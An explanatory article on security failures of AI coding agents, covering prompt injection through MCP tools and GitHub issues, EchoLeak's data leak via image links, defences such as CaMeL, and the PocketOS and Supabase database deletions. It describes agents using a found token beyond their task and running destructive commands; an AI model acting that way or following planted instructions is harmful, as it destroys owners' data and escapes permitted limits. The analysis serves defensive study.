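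Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, a similar weakness in databases. If a program pasted a visitor's text into a database command, the visitor could add commands of their own. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command. Current language models have no separate channels for instructions and data.

Tool definitions have the same weakness, because the model reads them as text too. A dishonest server operator, who supplies these definitions, could hide instructions in a tool's description, an attack security researchers call tool poisoning. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner point out that their own demonstration, by contrast, worked with entirely trustworthy tools.

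A host gives one model the tool definitions from all its servers, so a description from one server can influence how the model uses another server's tools. A server can also change its definitions after the user has approved the server. Some definitions include annotations about the tool's behaviour, for example that it only reads data. These annotations are the server's own claims, and the specification requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they trust the server.

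Even without a malicious server, confusion can arise if two servers offer a tool called `search`. The specification suggests adding a server identifier to the tool's name, but warns against using the server's self-reported name, because another server may have the same one.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together make this kind of theft possible: the agent can read private data, it reads text that an attacker may have written, and it can send information out. GitHub's server meets all three, because it lets an agent read private repositories, read public issues, and send information out through pull requests.

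Connecting an agent to several servers can also create a risk that none of them poses alone. Suppose an employee of the shop connects an agent to the customer database, a web browser and an e-mail account. The database has private data, web pages may have planted text, and the agent can send the data out by e-mail. MCP makes each connection quick to add, and none of the three servers can detect what the other two do.

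Removing any one of the conditions prevents data theft, but not all harm. An agent that reads a planted note and has access to `cancel_order` could cancel orders without sending any data out. An agent can also do serious damage with no attacker involved, as one did at the company PocketOS in April 2026.

EchoLeak, another case from 2025, could leak data through a line of markup instead of the API call used in the GitHub demonstration. The security company Aim Security found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's e-mail and documents. An outsider sent an employee an e-mail with planted text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that e-mail along with internal documents, and the planted text could lead it to include private data in the web address of an image. Displaying the answer made the browser request the image, and the request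 carried the data out without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers were affected.

### Training models to rank instructions

One defence is to train models to give some sources priority over others, as *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) proposed. The developer's standing instructions come first, then the user's messages, then text from tools. The training examples include conflicts between these sources, so the model learns to ignore an instruction in a web page if it contradicts the user. Wallace and colleagues report that this training made their model much harder to manipulate, with little loss of ordinary ability, though the model also refused some harmless requests.

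The ranking helps least when the user wants the agent to act on someone else's text. A developer may tell an agent to fix whatever the open GitHub issues report, and these issues are usually requests to change something. The agent must then follow an outsider's request to repair a button but not a request to read another repository. A fixed ranking of sources can't distinguish these requests, so the model has to judge which ones belong to the task.

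Safety training also doesn't guarantee that a model will resist prompt injection. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner chose Claude 4 Opus because it was new and had extensive safety training, and they describe the injections that worked as relatively simple. That model was released in May 2025, so its failure is weak evidence of how models released in late 2026 would do.

Even a low failure rate may not prevent an attack, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If a model followed planted instructions in 1 percent of attempts, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

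### Approval and narrow permissions

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. In the demonstration, an attentive owner who had asked only about the Pacman issues would have seen the agent request files from a private repository and could have refused. But Milanta and Beurer-Kellner say many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking, though they give no figures. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* describes this as their suspicion.

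The suspicion is plausible because an agent may make dozens of calls for one task, nearly all of them harmless, and a person who has to approve every one saves little time. The July 2026 specification still recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call and that clients show the arguments before sending them. These are recommendations, so a host that runs every call without asking still complies with MCP.

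Hosts can ask users for confirmation less often by asking only before sensitive operations. Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, says in the project's announcement that the new way of asking questions will let its tools check with the user before a query deletes data. Confirming deletions would not have prevented the GitHub leak, though, because the agent only read files and added text.

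Narrow permissions don't depend on anyone's attention. If the agent's credentials cover only the Pacman repository, planted text can't make it read the others. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner also suggest a rule that blocks any call to a second repository in the same session:

```
allow a GitHub call only if its owner and repository
match those of the earlier GitHub calls in this session
```

This rule would have stopped the demonstration at step 4, but it also prevents the agent from doing legitimate work across repositories, such as updating a program along with the library it uses. The rule covers only GitHub, so if the same agent can read the owner's e-mail, planted text in an issue could still lead it to copy a message into a pull request.

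The July 2026 version makes restrictions like these somewhat easier to enforce. A server can offer only the tools a user's credentials permit. The tool's name now also appears in a header outside the JSON, so a company's network software can block `cancel_order` without parsing the rest of the message. Neither change helps if the agent needs the dangerous tool for its job.

Developers can also run software that scans incoming text for planted instructions. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner say many existing detectors failed to catch their attack. They recommend their company's own monitoring tools instead.

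### CaMeL: fixing the plan first

CaMeL, a design by researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, limits what can happen if a model follows planted text. It uses two models. One is given the user's request but none of the untrusted data, and writes a program for the whole task. The other reads the untrusted data but can't call tools.

For the request in the GitHub demonstration, the program might look roughly like this, with invented function names:

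```
issues = list_issues(repo="pacman")
summary = ask_reader("Summarise these issues", issues)
show_user(summary)
```

The first model writes these three lines before the program fetches an issue. Only the second model, called through `ask_reader`, reads the planted text. That text could make the summary wrong or misleading, but it can't add a line that opens a private repository, because the program is already complete.

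A fixed plan doesn't prevent an attack if an outsider's text can supply an argument to a tool call. For example, if the user asks the agent to send a report to the address given in a document, an attacker may have changed that address. CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own interpreter, which records where each value came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, it checks these records against a policy. If the report is private and the address came from an untrusted document, the policy might block the e-mail or require the user's approval.

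CaMeL is more precise than a sandbox because it can allow one e-mail and block another according to where their contents came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits e-mail at all, planted text can still lead an agent to send private data in a message that looks ordinary.

Scripts written in advance also have a safety advantage over JSON calls, which are otherwise easier to check. An agent that writes JSON calls one at a time reads each result before choosing the next call, so text planted in any result can change what the agent does next. Planted text can't redirect a script that is already written, provided that the interpreter checks each value.

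*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) evaluates CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as e-mail, banking and travel, some with planted instructions. Agents using CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. An earlier version of the paper reported 67 percent for CaMeL.

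A loss of seven points is modest for a guarantee that doesn't depend on how well the model resists manipulation. But the guarantee covers only what the policies forbid. It doesn't prevent false statements in a summary, which a person might believe and act on. Someone also has to write a policy for each tool, and if the policies require approval too often, users go back to choosing "Always Allow".

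*Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticises CaMeL's use of Python for plans. CaMeL allows only part of Python, but even that part has features that make it hard to prove, before a program runs, where its data can go. The paper proposes a purpose-built language with simple conditions and loops that can't run forever.

The design works best when the user's request determines the steps, as in "summarise the open issues". It works less well when an agent has to read an issue to find out what to do next, and developers often use coding agents this way.

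## The PocketOS database deletion of April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. In April 2026 a coding agent that was trying to fix a login problem deleted the company's live database with one API request. Unlike in the GitHub demonstration, nobody had planted instructions for the agent to read.

Almost everything known about the deletion comes from two parties with a stake in who gets the blame. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, gave the customer's side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a long post on X. Mahmoud Abdelwahab responded for Railway, which hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

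### One request to Railway

According to Crane, the agent was the one built into the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing, it came across credentials that didn't match. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk. The deletion required an API token, a secret string that identifies the sender of a request, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains.

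The agent then ran a shell command that sent this to Railway's API:

```
{"query": "mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: \"3d2c42fb-...\") }"}
```

The outer layer is JSON, and the string inside it is a command in GraphQL, a query language for APIs. In GraphQL, a mutation is a request that changes data. The model put a backslash before each inner quotation mark, named an operation that exists, and used a genuine token. Railway's software deleted the volume, which held the production database that PocketOS's customers were using. Crane says it took nine seconds.

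The next morning, the rental companies had no record of the people who arrived to collect their cars. The newest backup Crane could reach was three months old. He restored it and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation e-mails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment service Stripe was still billing them.

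### Where the accounts conflict

The deletion happened on Friday, April 24. Crane wrote on Saturday that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", and he describes April 23 as the day before it. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also gives April 24. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) instead calls Sunday the day after the incident, which would put the deletion on Saturday, April 25.

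TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure. Crane says the task was in staging, and Railway agrees that the agent found the token by itself. But the token was in a file the agent could read, so the agent had access to production even if no one at PocketOS intended it.

The accounts differ most on what survived. Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from the last few months, which matches Crane's first post. Crane later announced that Railway had recovered the data, in a post that Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces with the date April 27. Abdelwahab also writes that the customer is running again "with all their data". No independent source has confirmed that the recovery was complete, but the two parties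 agree on this despite having argued in public.

Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the data was recovered within 30 minutes of the two men getting in touch, according to 6abc. But Crane wrote in his first post that he alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion and still had no answer about recovery more than 30 hours later. His customers therefore spent most of the weekend without their data.

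It is less clear what happened to the backups. According to Railway's documentation, which Crane quotes, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab writes that the request made the backups "look unavailable" in Railway's dashboard, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Cooper's statement mentions both kinds, so the recovered data could have come from either. Either way, Crane couldn't reach any recent copy that weekend.

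Railway then changed its API so that volumes deleted through it stay recoverable for 48 hours, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated May 1. Abdelwahab says that "all deletes" now work this way and that Railway also delays deleting the backups. But the changelog mentions only volumes, and a reply on Railway's behalf in the forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* (sungkhum) describes an update only to volume deletion, so it is safer to limit the claim to volumes. Railway also promised to make each token's level of access clearer.

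### What had to go wrong

Customers lost their data for a weekend because several weaknesses combined:

| Cause | Best evidence | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The model assumed that the deletion would affect only staging | The agent's own later explanation | Anthropic, Cursor |
| The token gave access to the whole account | Abdelwahab | PocketOS, Railway |
| The API deleted the volume at once, without confirmation | Abdelwahab and Crane | Railway |
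| Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume | Railway's documentation, as Crane quotes it | Railway, or PocketOS with a copy elsewhere |

Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could restrict a token's access. Crane says every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it permits everything. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to a single workspace, project or environment (such as staging), and that this token had the broadest scope available. He concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. Crane's complaint is too sweeping, but those limits control where a token works rather than which operations it allows. They couldn't have given PocketOS what it wanted, which was a token that could only manage domains.

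Railway had reason to expect the immediate deletion. Eleven days earlier, a customer reported in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) that they had deleted the wrong one of two volumes with the same `volumeDelete` request and lost production data. An employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard.

*How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, an earlier Railway post by Abdelwahab, describes the dashboard's protection. Only an administrator can make a destructive change there, and they must pass a second login check if the account has one. The software then notifies the administrators and waits. But the code in the post also has a branch that deletes a volume immediately if the caller hasn't requested a delay, and the API request seems to have taken a similar path.

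### The agent's written "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database, and published the answer as a confession. The agent wrote that it had "guessed" that the deletion would affect only staging, without checking whether staging and production shared the volume. It added that it hadn't read Railway's documentation and should have asked first.

The model's apology is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model keeps no record of why it wrote an earlier command. The model answered Crane, who owned the lost data, by continuing a conversation that presumably contained its standing rules, the command, the result and Crane's question. An apology that says which rules the command broke is a likely continuation of that conversation, whatever led the model to write the command. The model might have written much the same apology if it had copied the wrong volume's identifier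 by mistake.

A log of the session could verify part of the answer by showing whether the agent opened Railway's documentation or looked up the volume's environment before deleting the volume. Crane's post quotes the answer but not the log. No log can confirm the guess, so the first cause in the table is the least certain.

In its answer, the agent also applies one of the quoted rules too broadly. The rule forbids destructive git commands unless the user requests them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command. The model seems to have extended this rule afterwards to cover the deletion, though Crane takes the answer as proof that the agent knew its safety rules and broke them. *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, a brief item from The Verge, also advises caution about details that the chatbot itself reported.

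Developers could get better evidence by returning the agent to its state just before the deletion and running it many times, changing one thing at a time, such as the wording of a rule or whether the volume has "production" in its name. If deletions became rare when the name included "production", that would support the explanation about staging. Neither Crane nor Railway reports such a test.

### Infrastructure failure or model failure

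Crane blames both vendors but considers Railway's failures "arguably worse than Cursor's" because they affect every customer with production data there. He also argues that rules in a prompt are only advice to a model, so the real limits have to be in the API and the token system. Techzine also concludes that such rules don't work as enforceable controls. The April 13 deletion supports this view, since the same request caused the same kind of loss and nothing in that thread suggests an agent was involved.

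Railway attributed more of the responsibility to the agent. Cooper called it a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions. Abdelwahab pointed out that nobody had asked it to delete anything, and that it treated deletion as a reasonable step toward fixing something else. The strongest evidence for this view is that the agent took the token from an unrelated file and used it for a purpose PocketOS had never approved. That would be a serious fault in an employee even if the deletion had been easy to undo. AI laboratories also reported cases in 2026 in which their own agents accessed external systems without authorisation.

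Cursor's part is harder to judge because Crane doesn't say in his post whether the agent had standing permission to run commands without asking. He quotes Cursor's documentation as advertising guardrails that can stop shell commands from altering or destroying production systems. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the event.

The model's behaviour led to the deletion, but the infrastructure allowed a single request to disrupt customers for a weekend. For a company choosing what to fix, the infrastructure comes first, because Railway needed only days to change its API for every caller, human or not, while better training only makes a bad command less likely. The model's behaviour is still a problem, since the same agent with a token for a payment service could have done damage that no hosting company could reverse.

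### Claude Opus 5 and the shadow database

A newer model made a similar mistake three months later. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), dated July 28, records a developer's report that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the live database of a personal website. Alexander Antipov (2026) gives the details in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, an article on the Russian news site SecurityLab.

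The developer had connected the agent directly to the database, hosted by Supabase, and let it run commands and repair the schema by itself. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command in Prisma, a tool that manages database structure. One of the command's settings takes the address of a shadow database, a disposable database that Prisma empties and rebuilds for comparison. The agent set it to the address of the production database.

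Prisma wiped all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from an outdated folder of instructions. The site lost nearly 130 entries about software tools, along with its users and their reviews. Two tables disappeared completely because the old instructions didn't include them. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

As at PocketOS, the command was well formed and pointed to a real database, but the wrong one. Unlike the PocketOS agent, this one didn't have to search for a token, because the developer had given it production access. The command also looked harmless, since "diff" normally means a comparison, whereas `volumeDelete` is clearly a deletion.

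The agent reported this mistake without being asked. It wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, then told the developer that the database was gone and took the blame. Reporting the mistake was useful, but it doesn't make the model's account of the cause any more reliable. The only evidence for the case is one developer's Reddit post, so it can't show whether Opus 5 makes such mistakes more or less often than Opus 4.6.

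### Tokens, confirmation, delay and dry runs

Whether a narrower token would have protected PocketOS depends on how it was restricted. This table applies Railway's token types to the event. The last column is an inference from Abdelwahab's descriptions.

| Token | Gives access to | Could it have deleted the volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything in all the user's workspaces | Yes |
| Workspace | One workspace | Yes, if the database was in that workspace |
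| Project | One project, or one environment in it | Yes, unless it covered another project or only staging |
| OAuth | What a user grants to an outside program | Only if the user had granted this permission |

PocketOS wanted to manage the domains of its services, and some of those domains presumably pointed to production, so a token limited to the production environment might still have been able to delete the database. Crane wants tokens to be limited by operation, so that a token for managing domains can't delete a volume. Such a limit would have stopped the request whatever the model assumed. In the Opus 5 case, the equivalent would have been read-only access to production, which Antipov's article lists as a recommended precaution.

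Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server instead of tokens stored on disk. Users log in through a browser, choose the projects to share and receive a short-lived token. His claim that the fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong, because an agent that also has a shell can still use any other token it finds, as the one at PocketOS did.

Crane also wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't supply. One of his suggestions, typing the volume's name, doesn't meet this requirement because an agent can look up the name and type it. Asking a person by text message or e-mail would. If Railway had asked Crane on Friday afternoon whether to delete the production volume, he would almost certainly have refused. The message would have to explain what would be lost, since few people would recognise the volume from an identifier like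 `3d2c42fb`, and a person shown `prisma migrate diff` might well have approved it.

Requiring confirmation also interferes with programs that delete things on purpose. Abdelwahab notes that deployment scripts rely on the API to carry out any authenticated request. Railway instead chose to delay deletions, which lets those scripts keep working. Of all the remedies, this one would have best suited the PocketOS case, because Crane was contacting Railway within ten minutes of the deletion and could have used a 48-hour undo almost at once.

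However, the delay protects only whole volumes. An agent with access to the database itself could delete the tables and leave the volume in place, much as Prisma did. Someone also has to notice the loss within two days, which is likely for a booking system but less likely for an archive that people rarely open.

A dry run shows what a command would do without doing it. Railway's dashboard similarly collects changes and displays them for review before they take effect. If the agent had used a preview that named the production database, it or a person watching might have stopped the deletion. The agent could also have looked up the volume's environment before sending the request. By its own account, which is unreliable, it didn't.

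Another deletion shows the value of having a person read the preview. *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Alexey Grigorev had Claude Code manage his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and removes them from a written description. He gave the agent a file that described two websites, and it removed both, along with 2.5 years of records. Amazon restored the data within about a day. Grigorev now reviews every plan and runs destructive commands himself. These precautions might not have saved the Supabase database, because the command that wiped it was supposed to compare two versions of a schema.

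### Withholding uncertain calls

Software could also hold back a call when the model's uncertainty about it appears high. In April 2026, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues published *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, which they believe is the first systematic test of this idea. They gave eight open models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters about 1,000 single-turn requests from the Berkeley leaderboard. They checked each call against the answer key and tested whether various uncertainty scores could separate right calls from wrong ones.

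The simplest successful score adds up the model's uncertainty about each token y₁, …, y_L of the call:

```
u = − Σ log p(yᵢ | prompt, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)     summed over i = 1, …, L
```

Suppose a call has 40 tokens, and the model gives 39 of them a probability of 0.999 and the other a probability of 0.5. The score is about 0.73, which corresponds to a probability of 48 percent for the whole call. The average per token is much less informative because it corresponds to a probability of 98 percent, which nearly hides the doubtful token.

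Ye and colleagues compared this score with several others, including semantic entropy. To compute semantic entropy, the software has the model write ten answers and groups those that mean the same. The score rises as the answers spread over more groups. The table gives the AUROC for all four kinds of answerable request combined. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong call gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

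| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Sum over tokens that affect the meaning | 0.78 |
| Sum over all tokens | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy, grouping calls with the same syntax tree | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy, grouping only identical text | 0.72 |
| Least certain token | 0.72 |
| Average over all tokens | 0.71 |
| Prompting the model to judge its own answer | 0.68 |
| Number of tokens | 0.61 |

Leaving out tokens that only serve the format, such as an equals sign, raised the AUROC slightly, but the gain was not statistically significant. Ten samples were no better than one because the models gave most tokens such a high probability that most samples repeated the same call, including its mistakes. The average token probability was 0.97, compared with 0.71 when the models answered general questions in prose.

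In one example, Qwen2.5-7B was asked for the value of Rodin's sculpture *The Kiss* and added `year=1882`, a parameter that the function doesn't have. The model assigned a probability near 1 to almost every token and a slightly lower probability to fewer than five, including the wrong one. A score based on the sum can detect that small difference, while ten samples may all contain the error.

Withholding the 30 percent of calls with the highest uncertainty raised accuracy on the hardest kind of request from 79 to 86 percent. Out of 100 such requests, about 21 calls would be wrong. The 30 withheld calls would include about 11 of these and 19 correct ones, and the other 10 wrong calls would still run. That is an improvement, but it is a poor safeguard if a single wrong call can delete a company's database.

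Ye and colleagues also included requests that none of the available functions could fulfil, and kept the cases where a model made a call anyway. These cases are closest to the PocketOS event, where the agent should not have made the call. The sum over all tokens did a little better here, with an AUROC of 0.81 when they mixed these cases with the simplest requests, and withholding 30 percent of the calls raised accuracy by about ten points.

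Even so, the uncertainty score might have been low for the request that deleted the PocketOS volume. Once the agent had written a plan to delete a particular volume, that plan nearly determined the tokens of the request. The doubtful step came earlier, when the model chose deletion as a way to fix the credentials. Ye and colleagues tested only single-turn requests and leave open how to combine uncertainty over a longer task.

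PocketOS probably couldn't have calculated this score anyway, because the companies behind leading models tend not to reveal token probabilities through their APIs. It could have asked the model for its next command ten times and compared the results. But if the model had made the same assumption about staging each time, all ten commands would have matched.
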